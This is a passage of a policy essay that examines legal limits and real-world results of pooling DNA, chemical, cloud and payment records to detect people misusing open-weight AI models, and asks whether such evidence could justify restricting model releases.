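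Antitrust law also limits pooling. Companies that swap customer lists and prices can use them to divide up the market, and an agreement not to serve certain people can look like a boycott. Courts have accepted sharing for a narrow protective purpose, though. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had exchanged details of contractors who were cheating them by ordering more cement than their building jobs needed. The Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in sharing information to prevent fraud. A DNA clearinghouse would face less antitrust risk if it listed refused orders and the reasons, left out prices, and let each company decide for itself whether to serve a listed customer.

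Cybersecurity companies have had firmer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of hacking with one another and with the government. It shields them from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and requires them to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. But a purchase of DNA is not a threat to a computer network, so the law doesn't cover Dale's order and is useful mainly as a model for one that would.

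Congress has struggled to renew CISA 2015, the cyber information-sharing law. It briefly lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, a post on the technology blog The IT Nerd (2026). A stopgap passed in September 2026 extended it until 11 December. The House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in November asking them to keep that provision (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, whose committee handles the law, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A law protecting biosecurity clearinghouses might be just as exposed to unrelated disputes, and companies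 would hesitate to build a clearinghouse around a protection that expires every few months.

### Europe's rule of one purpose at a time

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to collect, use or share personal data. A French shop that reports Dale for trying to buy an explosives precursor has one because the law requires the report. A German DNA company with no such duty could rely on its "legitimate interests". The GDPR's preamble says these include alerting the authorities to possible crimes or threats to public security, "in individual cases" or in several cases relating to the same crime or threat. That would cover the company reporting Dale, but not sharing all its order records every month.

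The GDPR also has a principle of purpose limitation. The DNA company collected the student's address to deliver a parcel, and it can't use the address for an incompatible purpose unless she consents or a law allows it. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate to an aim such as public security. A further rule, which restricts how private organisations handle data about criminal offences, applies to a shared list of refused customers. From July 2027, new anti-money-laundering rules will let banks and other regulated firms form information-sharing partnerships under strict conditions, but these rules don't cover DNA companies.

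Once a report reaches the police, the Law Enforcement Directive requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims and other people, and between facts and personal assessments. Dale's order is a fact, while the reviewer's doubt about his story is an assessment. A pooled database that stored both as "suspicious" would blur that distinction.

The EU Court of Justice has been stricter than the US Supreme Court about companies keeping records, at least for communications. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications for six months to two years. The judges objected that the law covered people with no link to crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled out national laws that required general retention to fight crime, but it allowed targeted retention to fight serious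 crime. It also said a court or independent body should normally approve police access in advance.

Governments complained that they couldn't know in advance whose records they would need. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court relaxed its position and allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. It also allowed companies to keep everyone's internet addresses for a limited period to help fight serious crime.

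These rulings concern phone and internet companies, so they don't settle how long a DNA company may keep its orders. European tax laws require businesses to keep invoices for years, and a receipt for one gene reveals less about a person than two years of phone records. But the rulings are based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the court has applied similar reasoning outside telecommunications, including to airline passenger data. A law that made every supplier copy every order into a police database would have to pass a similar test.

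In *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), the Latvian tax authority had asked a website to send it, every month, the details of everyone who advertised a car there. The EU court said such a request could be lawful, but only if the data were necessary for a specific purpose and covered no more time than strictly necessary. After a credible warning, an authority might therefore be able to request three months of orders for one rare product, but a permanent feed of all records would be much harder to justify.

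The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but is no longer bound by new rulings from the EU court. Its law lets companies disclose personal data to prevent or detect crime, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made crime prevention a recognised legitimate interest, so companies don't have to weigh it against the customer's interests each time. British intelligence agencies can also hold "bulk personal datasets", which are mostly about people of no interest to them, under warrants that a minister issues and a judicial commissioner approves. This system might already give the intelligence agencies, but no one else, a legal way to pool these records. Privacy campaigners object in principle to holding data on people nobody suspects, while the agencies say they need the whole dataset to find the few people who matter.

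### Records in another country

If Dale orders from a company in Germany, the FBI can't simply subpoena it. The FBI would usually ask the German government to obtain the evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average, which may be fast enough for a trial but is too slow to stop an attack.

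Investigators can get cloud records from other countries faster. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data under their control wherever they store it, and it allows agreements that let foreign police send orders directly to those providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Within the EU, rules that took effect in August 2026 let authorities order a cloud company in another member state to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These laws don't help investigators get records from a DNA company or a chemical shop, which would reveal more about Dale's intentions than the cloud provider's records.

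The GDPR limits transfers of personal data out of Europe, and a foreign court's order alone does not normally make such a transfer lawful. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give foreign police data stored there without official approval. A third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, so a global pool would need the Chinese government's permission. Countries might find it easier to agree on technical standards. Hopkins recommends that American screening rules follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization, which would make a report from one country easier to understand in another.

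### The four kinds of record under American law

| Record | What the company can report now | What the government needs a demand or order for | What would need a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Any worrying order. NSTM-6 will require reports from approved suppliers | The file of a customer the company won't discuss, by subpoena | Compulsory reports from suppliers outside NSTM-6; regular copies of all orders |
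| Chemical sales | Any worrying sale. Reports are compulsory for listed drug precursors | A buyer's records, by subpoena | A general duty to report suspicious purchases; a register of ordinary sales |
| Cloud GPU rentals | Very little outside emergencies and threats to the provider itself | Account details by subpoena, usage logs by court order, files by warrant | Routine reports on suspicious customers; compulsory scanning of rented machines, which might still be unconstitutional |
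| Bank and card payments | Suspicious activity reports, and compulsory reports of large cash transactions | Account records, often with notice to the customer | Sharing suspicious activity reports with suppliers; regular copies of all payments |

Passing a new law listed in the last column would not remove the constitutional doubts, which are greatest where the entry involves copies of all the records. The EU differs most in the chemicals row, where it already requires reports of suspicious purchases of explosives precursors.

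Congress could also let suppliers compare records without giving anyone a copy of them all. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, the Senate's DNA screening bill would have suppliers use privacy-preserving methods to detect orders that a customer has split between companies. In principle, two companies could learn that their orders fit together without revealing their other customers to each other. That would help if Dale had ordered half a gene from each, but it would not connect either order to his chemical purchase or his GPUs, because the bill covers only the DNA trade.

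## How have existing pooled databases performed?

Governments and banks already pool commercial records to look for drug makers, terrorists and money launderers. Several of these systems have collected the kind of data an FBI official would want in order to find Dale, though none was built to detect help from an AI model.

| System | Who contributes | Who can search | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
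| NPLEx, a US log of cold medicine sales | Pharmacies and shops, in states that require it | Police; the seller sees only whether to stop the sale | State laws, built on a 2006 federal one |
| ARCOS, a US record of opioid shipments | Drug makers and distributors | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Controlled Substances Act |
| Programme Global Shield, on explosives precursors | Customs services | Customs services, and police who sign up | Voluntary agreement through the World Customs Organization |
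| EU passenger name records | Airlines | A special unit in each member state | EU directive of 2016 |
| Section 314(a) requests | US financial firms, which must search their own files | FinCEN, for investigators | USA PATRIOT Act |
| Section 314(b) sharing | US financial firms that register | The same firms, by asking one another | USA PATRIOT Act |
| Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, UK | Banks that join | Banks and police, working on a case together | Crime and Courts Act 2013 |
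| COSMIC, Singapore | Six large banks | The same banks and the financial regulator | 2023 change to financial services law |

### Cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that can also be used to make methamphetamine. A 2006 federal law limited how much each customer could buy and made sellers keep a log. A shop's paper log couldn't show what the customer had bought elsewhere, so many states began requiring electronic logs. The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) links these logs. The clerk enters the customer's ID, and the system stops the sale if the customer has already reached the limit in any participating state.

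Thirty-eight states have used NPLEx, according to the *NPLEx* page of its supplier, Equifax. The medicine's manufacturers pay for the system, so it is free for states, shops and police. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to pay, since the main alternative was to make the medicine prescription-only. GAO's *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013) warned that this funding might not last.

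In 2011 the system stopped about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, equal to 2.8 percent of the 15.5 million purchases recorded there. In 2017 it blocked about 1.8 million boxes, according to NADDI (2018), an association of drug diversion investigators. But a block shows only that a customer had reached the limit or broken another rule, such as the minimum age, so a parent buying medicine for three sick children could be blocked.

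GAO also looked at whether police found fewer drug laboratories in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest. The counts include dumped chemicals and equipment as well as working laboratories.

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

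The early fall in incidents followed the limits on sales and, in all three states, began before tracking did. Incidents then rose despite the tracking. GAO attributed the rise partly to a simpler way of making the drug and partly to "smurfing", in which producers recruit other people to buy for them so that no single buyer exceeds the limit. In one Tennessee case, police used a routine traffic stop to uncover a buying ring that had been active for nine months. The tracking system had blocked one of the ring's purchases.

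These figures don't prove that the log had no effect. Incidents were rising across the country, and might have risen faster without it. Incidents are also counted only when police find them, so a log that helped police find laboratories would raise the count. GAO heard of such help. A Tennessee task force set an alert in the log for a man it already suspected, received an email when he next bought the medicine, and discovered that he had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. Other officers said they consulted the log after finding a laboratory, to estimate how much medicine someone had bought, rather than to look for suspects.

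Blocking sales can also deprive police of evidence. Tennessee and Indiana previously used systems that recorded excessive sales without stopping them, so police could identify buyers who had broken the law and ask for search warrants. Officers in both states told GAO that investigations became slower once NPLEx started blocking those sales, because fewer people exceeded the limit. If a DNA company refuses Dale's order without reporting it, investigators lose the same kind of lead.

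Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead. Using a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, GAO linked Oregon's rule to a fall of more than 90 percent in the rate of incidents. Two earlier studies had not found this effect, and incidents in the states bordering Oregon fell by 76 to 94 percent without such a rule. Some of the later declines may reflect less reporting, because the DEA had no money to clean up laboratories for much of 2011, which removed one reason for local police to report them. Mississippi has since dropped its prescription rule and required sellers to join the industry-funded tracking system, according to Citeline's *Pseudoephedrine Tide Turns*.

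The drug trade has meanwhile moved away from the ingredient that NPLEx tracks. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) found that the methamphetamine it profiled from seizures across the United States was made mainly from a different precursor. An analyst who judged the methamphetamine supply by the NPLEx log would have been falsely reassured by ordinary sales of cold medicine.

### Opioid shipments

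ARCOS, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System, tracks controlled drugs from the manufacturer to the pharmacy, hospital or doctor. About 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year to it, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Usefulness of Data on Suspicious Opioid Orders* (2020). It doesn't record patients, but it can show that a pharmacy in a small town is buying far more oxycodone than neighbouring pharmacies.

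The DEA had these data throughout the opioid epidemic. It also sets the annual limit on how much of each drug companies may produce, and its 2013 limit for oxycodone was more than four times the 2002 limit. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded in its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) that the agency was slow to respond to the epidemic and did not use its data effectively.

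Part of the problem was delay. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA waited up to a year for complete data. An official said a problem emerging in 2018 might not show up in the agency's analysis until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had found in hundreds of people who died of overdoses.

The DEA handled reports of suspicious orders worse. Drug companies must tell the agency about orders that are unusually large or frequent, or that don't fit the usual pattern, and in 2008 it built a database for these reports. Around 1,400 companies had to report, but the inspectors found reports from only eight in the database. Those eight had broken DEA rules and then signed agreements to report to headquarters. The rest sent their reports to local offices, which never uploaded them. When the inspectors asked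 to see these reports, staff couldn't find them. Local offices had no access to the database until 2017, and one manager called the database a "joke".

The rules also didn't require a company to say why it considered an order suspicious, so companies applied different standards and analysts often had to guess the reason. The same problem could arise under NSTM-6, under which screeners will send flagged DNA orders to the authorities. A report without the customer's explanation would lack the part of the file that best distinguishes Dale from the doctoral student.

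Better data would not have helped unless the DEA was willing to act on them. The agency's strongest tool is an order that immediately stops a company or doctor from handling controlled drugs. It issued 45 of these orders in fiscal 2012, 14 in fiscal 2013, and no more than 14 in any year after that through 2017. Officials gave several reasons for the drop, including a judge's criticism of the agency's evidence and the end of two large operations against Florida clinics.

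GAO found in 2020 that the DEA still did little analysis on its own initiative. Much of its work with the data was in response to requests from field offices. GAO suggested simple automatic checks, such as comparing orders in one area with those in nearby areas. By then, Congress had required a central database of suspicious orders, and DEA (2025) describes a duty to report to it.

ARCOS has been more useful for examining past shipments. In 2019 a federal court handling lawsuits against drug companies released part of the database, and newspapers counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012. The figures helped the public and the courts see which companies had supplied which towns, but they came years too late to prevent the deliveries.

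### The 41 names in Norway

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people by setting off a car bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then shooting people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Seven months earlier, customs had emailed his name to the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST).

The email came out of Programme Global Shield, in which customs services from more than 70 countries agreed to tell one another about shipments of explosives precursors. The programme began operating in November 2010. PST's review of its work before the attacks describes what happened next.

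Customs noticed that a Norwegian man other than Breivik had imported one of the monitored chemicals from a firm in Poland. A customs officer then searched Norway's currency register, a government database of payments to and from other countries, and found that 41 people, including Breivik, had made 63 payments to the same firm during 2010. On 3 December the officer sent PST the importer's details and the search results.

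PST looked up the importer that day and found nothing, but nobody looked up the 41. The email was archived in March 2011, and PST closed the file in May without taking action. Its departments had spent months without settling who was responsible for Global Shield. According to a parliamentary question to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, another reason was that private imports of chemicals were not a priority.

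Press reports made the warning sound clearer than it was. The Taipei Times (2012), for example, reported that the security service had learned that Breivik had bought a bomb-making chemical. The list showed payments to a firm but not what anyone had bought.

PST worked out what it would have found if it had checked every name. Its own intelligence register contained one of the 41 names, but not Breivik's. By the following spring, ordinary police databases had entries on 22 of the 41, but mostly for things like gun licences, drink-driving and, in one case, loud music. One entry, for a 31-year-old man with an old fine for graffiti and two registered guns, appears to be Breivik's. A teenager on the list had reportedly phoned a farm supplier to ask about materials for explosives, and another had set off a small charge. An officer who sorted the names by police record would probably have visited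 those boys first.

Even so, one real attacker among 41 names is a positive predictive value of 2.4 percent, three times the figure in the earlier invented example of DNA orders. At two days per name, checking the whole list would have taken 82 working days, which is manageable for a security service. But this calculation makes the method look better than it is, because the list is famous for having Breivik on it. Other countries in the programme presumably produced lists of harmless customers, and a fair estimate would count those too.

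Opinions differ on whether PST, Norway's security service, could have stopped Breivik. A confidential US customs report suggested that better coordination between Norwegian police and customs could have prevented the attacks, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011). The official 22 July Commission (2012), which warned about hindsight in its introduction, found that better routines and a broader focus might have alerted PST to Breivik, but that it had no basis for saying PST could or should have averted the attacks (NewsInEnglish.no, 2012).

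The commission's position seems right on this evidence. A check of police databases would not have exposed him. Visiting his home or asking the Polish firm what he had ordered might have, but officers would have needed a reason to do that for 41 people.

### Air passengers

The European Union has the best published figures on how many alerts from a mass database remain after human review. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passengers' booking details, such as their route, contact information and means of payment, to each country's passenger information unit. Software compares these with police databases and with set criteria for suspicious travel. Staff must review each match before the unit passes it on.

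In its 2020 review of the directive, the European Commission reported that the software had flagged 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019, and that units had passed on 0.11 percent after review. Out of a million passengers, that is

5,900 flagged → 1,100 passed on

so staff dropped about four of every five matches. The 1,100 aren't all criminals, because passing on a name only means that a police or customs officer should consider it. The figures also combine two quite different searches. A match with a police database concerns somebody the authorities already want to find, while a match with travel criteria may concern someone they have never heard of. Only the second resembles a search for Dale.

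A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on it in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The judges noted that at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 had turned out to be false matches. They let the directive stand, but read it narrowly:

- Countries may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel.
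- They may collect data on all flights within the EU only while they face a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must choose particular routes or airports.
- They may not keep everyone's data for the full five years. After six months, there must be objective evidence connecting a passenger to such a crime.
- People must set the criteria in advance, so a machine-learning system may not revise them by itself.

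The last limit would matter to anyone who wanted software to discover which combinations of DNA orders, chemicals and GPU rentals were worrying. The court reasoned that staff can't properly review a match, and a passenger can't challenge it, if nobody can explain why the program made it. The same argument would apply to the student's purchases. The six-month limit would also be a problem for a purchase database, since Park's purchases in the Palm Springs case spanned more than two years. The ruling goes further than the earlier ones on phone records, because the court accepted the search of every passenger at the border but refused to let records of harmless travellers accumulate.

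### Banks

Banks' information-sharing channels mostly avoid a central archive. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, more than 14,000 financial institutions search their own files for names FinCEN sends them. FinCEN has said that about 95 percent of the requests on which it received feedback contributed to arrests or indictments. This figure is not comparable to the 4 percent of suspicious activity reports that led to an inquiry in the old bank survey, because the two measure different things. A 314(a) request also starts with someone investigators already have good reason to suspect, so many of those arrests might have happened anyway.

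Several thousand institutions have registered to share information under section 314(b), but they don't have to answer each other's questions, and a bank has no reason to ask until it notices something odd.

Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, set up in 2015, has staff from the large banks meet with the police. The police describe a case, and the banks search their own records for connections. According to the National Crime Agency, which runs the taskforce, it has supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £86 million. These figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. The taskforce also depends on people who know one another and can discuss a few hundred cases, so it would be hard to expand to a million customers.

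Singapore's COSMIC, which began in April 2024, comes closest to what the DNA companies lack. A bank that sees several warning signs in a customer can ask another bank about the customer. If it decides to close the account over serious suspicions, it can post an alert for the other banks. With a similar system, a second DNA company would have known that the first had refused Dale. One of COSMIC's priorities is the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but it concentrates on commercial customers, and Dale has an ordinary personal account. COSMIC also has only six members and a short record.

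The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow partnerships from July 2027, with a similar safeguard. A bank will have to assess another member's information itself before dropping a customer because of it. Five Dutch banks set up a company in 2020 to monitor their business customers' payments together, with the names replaced by codes. They wound down this more ambitious project in 2024 after the regulation's final text left little room for joint monitoring on that scale.

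Some evidence suggests that such monitoring would find more. In Project Aurora (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, generated artificial payment data containing known money laundering. At best, analysing payments across institutions found three times as much laundering as each bank's separate rules did, and cut false positives by 80 percent. But this approach suits money laundering because launderers move money through chains of accounts. Dale pays three companies once each, so there is no chain to trace.

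### Matching without handing over the list

Two companies can find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest. The technique is called private set intersection. Suppose two DNA companies each have a list of customers they have refused. A program turns each name into a number, h, in the same way at both companies. Each company then chooses a secret number, a for the first and b for the second, and uses it to scramble its list:

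1. The first company calculates hᵃ for each of its names and sends the results to the second.
2. The second raises them to the power b, which gives hᵃᵇ, and sends them back in the same order.
3. The second company also sends its own list as hᵇ, and the first raises those to the power a, which gives hᵇᵃ.

Since hᵃᵇ and hᵇᵃ are equal, a name on both lists produces the same final number, so the first company can see which of its names matched. The companies use a form of arithmetic in which working backwards from the result to h is impractical. Scrambling the names once without a secret number wouldn't be enough, because either company could scramble a whole phone book and look for matches.

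Methods in this family are already used at large scale. Google has used one since 2019 to warn people that a password has leaked, without learning the password. SecureDNA's screening uses related cryptography and is free to DNA companies. In 2015 Estonian statisticians used a different method, in which several servers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. They linked ten million tax records with half a million education records to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. The study shows that separate institutions can answer a question about linked records without anyone seeing the combined file, although it produced statistics and didn't identify individuals.

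Matching two lists privately takes little computing time. *Efficient Batched Oblivious PRF with Applications to Private Set Intersection* (Kolesnikov et al., 2016) describes matching two lists of about a million entries in 3.8 seconds. Agreeing on what to match is harder. A man who is "Dale Smith" at one company and "D. R. Smith" at another produces two unrelated numbers, so both companies have to record names, birth dates or ID numbers in exactly the same form. A false identity defeats the match, as it does in NPLEx. Somebody also has to decide who receives the matches and what they may do with them. A pooled database has the same legal problem, but it includes far more innocent people.

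Companies can share a list of refused customers without cryptography if they accept that other members will see their entries. Mastercard already runs such a list for merchants, called MATCH. When a bank stops handling a merchant's card payments for reasons such as fraud, it must add the merchant to MATCH, and other banks check the list before accepting a new merchant. Entries stay for five years. In Britain, members of the non-profit Cifas share records of customers they believe have committed fraud, and their fees pay for the service.

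These lists are cheap to run because they contain only bad outcomes. But a shop wrongly listed on MATCH may be unable to take cards anywhere, and a Cifas entry can make it hard to open a bank account. Cifas tells members not to refuse someone because of an entry alone. A list of refused DNA customers would need a similar rule and a way to appeal. Otherwise, a start-up that failed one company's check because its paperwork was late could lose access to every company that uses the list.

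### Does anything join the four sectors?

None of these systems routinely combines records from two or more of the four sectors (DNA companies, chemical suppliers, cloud providers and payment firms). NPLEx and Global Shield cover chemicals, ARCOS covers medicines, and the bank channels cover money. Police do combine records by hand once they have a suspect, as they did in the Phillips case.

The Norwegian list comes closest to a search across sectors without a suspect, because a chemical shipment determined which payments were examined. It included the right name, but the conditions that made this possible would be hard to reproduce for Dale. Norway already had a register of foreign payments that customs could search, and the seller was a small firm that only 41 people had paid that year. The same search on a large DNA company or cloud provider would return thousands of customers. If Dale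 had bought his chemical in a Norwegian shop, the currency register would have had no record of the payment.

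## Could this evidence justify restricting open weights?

Suppose the police catch someone whose laptop proves that he was trying to build a weapon with guidance from an open model. A government might then want to stop developers from publishing similar models. To justify that, it would have to show that open models create additional danger and that restricting new releases would still reduce it.

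### Marginal risk

The *Background* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report sets three conditions for marginal risk, its term for the added danger. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. It must also come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

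Suppose the police confirm 20 cases in which an open model helped. A search engine would have done just as well in eight of them, a hosted model would have given the same advice in another six, and an older open model would have in four more. This particular model therefore added something in only two cases. Even those two don't meet the third condition, because they are evidence about a published model and the government wants to restrict an unpublished one. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another.

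The restriction also has to work. In a simple version of the decision, a government should restrict a release if

p × H × e > C

where p is the probability that the release adds serious risk, H is the harm to expect if it does, e is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of restricting. Dale's case raises p. If H is 100, C is 10 and the restriction would prevent half the harm, p has to exceed 20 percent. If it would prevent only a tenth, p would have to exceed 100 percent, so no number of cases like Dale's could justify it.

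The value of e depends largely on other countries. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that the risks will persist if other countries able to build such models don't restrict them too. An August 2026 article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send users to Chinese models.

That argument has become a little weaker. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), on 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list and required companies to register exports of them immediately. The draft covers large models that pass certain technical thresholds. Alibaba then released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. If both countries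 held back their strongest models, a restriction in either would prevent more harm, but smaller models and those already published would remain available.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that nobody can recall weights once a developer publishes them. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even if every hosting site had deleted the model, people could have kept sharing it with one another.

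Purchase records come even later. Suppose a developer publishes a model in March, Dale downloads it in June and orders his DNA in September, and the police finish examining his laptop in December. The government would get its evidence nine months after the release. At the pace Epoch AI recorded in early 2026, developers would have published about a dozen more open-weight models by then.

NTIA calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during this period, but purchases by people using the closed model may not give warning in time. Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at about four months, while Dale's case took six months from download to proof. Some cases move faster. For example, the FBI arrested Aldawsari 22 days after the supplier's tip. But the logs of a company that hosts a model are the better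 early warning, because the company can read a worrying conversation before its customer has ordered anything.

Evidence from Dale's case can therefore only affect decisions about later models. Blocking a model about as capable as the one he used achieves little, because the old one is still available. Blocking a more capable model might achieve a lot, but his case doesn't show what that model can do. Officials would have to work out which steps Dale couldn't have managed alone and test whether the new model is better at them.

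### Checkpoints or release limits?

Some people would leave models open and rely on other defences. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommends abandoning export controls and keeping a mix of open and proprietary models, so that defensive tools spread widely. Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest, since open models run on Nvidia's chips and in Microsoft's data centres.

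The open letter that FAI helped organise calls for the other half of this position, mandatory screening of DNA orders. It doesn't endorse open release, as several signatories run companies whose best models are closed. Still, screening has an advantage over release limits because it works on Dale whichever model he used, including one published years ago, and even if he used a textbook.

Suppliers' records don't help when the harm requires no physical goods. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This is downstream evidence about an open-weight model, but it came from studying attacks, not from suppliers' records. People who think the main danger is hacking or fake images have less reason to trust physical checkpoints than people who worry about pathogens.

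Others want tests to determine whether a model's weights can be released. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should still have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American developers publish weights on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the developers would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Such tests have the great merit of coming before release, which nobody can undo.

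But someone has to run them well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped test Kimi K3 in July and has since changed its name, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Tests of a model can also be a poor guide to what people do with it. Models were already doing well on biology benchmarks when a 2025 study found that they gave novices little help in a real laboratory. SecureBio and RAND later read the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Homeland Security News Wire). Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so the result may be out of date.

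A third group would use both kinds of evidence, treating cases like Dale's as a check on the tests. NTIA planned to watch models and their downstream effects together, and RAND recommends several layers of defence, including limits on access, screening of materials and detection of misuse (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*).

The check works much better in one direction than in the other. Suppose testers have declared a model safe, and officials think there is a 10 percent chance that they are wrong. If the testers are right, people make one attempt with its help every two years. If they are wrong, people make ten a year. Suppose also that investigators recognise 4 percent of attempts, as in the earlier example of a quiet year. Then

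| What happens in a year | Chance if the testers are right | Chance if they are wrong | Probability afterwards that they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recognised case | 2% | 27% | 60% |
| No recognised case | 98% | 67% | 7% |

(These numbers are invented too.) One case turns a small doubt into a probable error, while a year without cases barely changes the estimate. This seems to me the best argument for keeping downstream evidence in the system. It can't show that a model is safe, but one well-investigated case could be a good reason to repeat the tests before the next release.

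### Four responses to a confirmed case

A government that has confirmed a case doesn't have to choose between limiting weights and doing nothing.

| Response | Speed | Main cost | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn suppliers | Days | More false reports | Yes |
| Ask hosting sites to remove the model | Days | Researchers lose easy access | Yes |
| Tighten screening | Weeks for a software update, a year or more for a new rule | Extra checks and delays for honest buyers | Yes |
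| Limit future releases | Months or years | Less research and competition | It can repeal the rule, but users may have moved elsewhere |

The obvious first step is to warn suppliers. The warning could describe Dale's cover story and delivery arrangements, much as FinCEN described the signs of deepfake fraud to banks. If the warning is too vague, staff will report many more people like the doctoral student.

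Hosting sites can remove a model just as quickly, but this does not affect copies people already have. NTIA expects removal to work better against large models, because people tend to run them in commercial data centres. A small altered model would probably reappear under another name.

A software fix can tighten screening quickly, as it did for AI-redesigned proteins, but a new rule like NSTM-6 takes far longer. Hopkins lists obstacles to going further, such as gridlock in Congress, limits on jurisdiction and the risk that industry will capture its regulator. Monrad and colleagues want 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, but only by 2030.

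Limits on releases face the hardest legal questions. Some commenters to NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. Export law might provide the authority, as it did for two of Anthropic's hosted models in June. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The first three responses require evidence only that Dale was trying to cause harm and how he went about it, though the request to hosting sites also requires knowing which model he used. Only a limit on future releases requires the full case for marginal risk. A cautious government could therefore warn suppliers in the first week, while the police were still working out whether the model made any difference.

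### Where current policy leaves room

American policy currently leaves little room for restricting open weights. The voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which President Trump ordered in June, excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending it to open-weight models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). An extended framework could take account of cases like Dale's, but only if its drafters included a provision for them.

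The administration has other tools for Chinese models. It has considered putting their developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and advising companies not to use the models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October it had listed none of the developers (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). The debate over these models has mostly concerned stolen technology and data security, so a confirmed case of misuse would add a new kind of argument. The White House accord with AI companies is about board committees, auditors and internal controls, judging by the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

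The White House's July policy on high-risk life sciences is a more promising opening because it calls for monitoring AI dangers (Nextgov/FCW, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). DNA companies' reports would fit that purpose well, but the policy concerns research, and Dale isn't a researcher.

The European Union has the clearest legal route. Its AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Police evidence about Dale could count at each stage.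 A recall would stop the developer from distributing the weights in Europe, but it would not remove the copy Dale already has.

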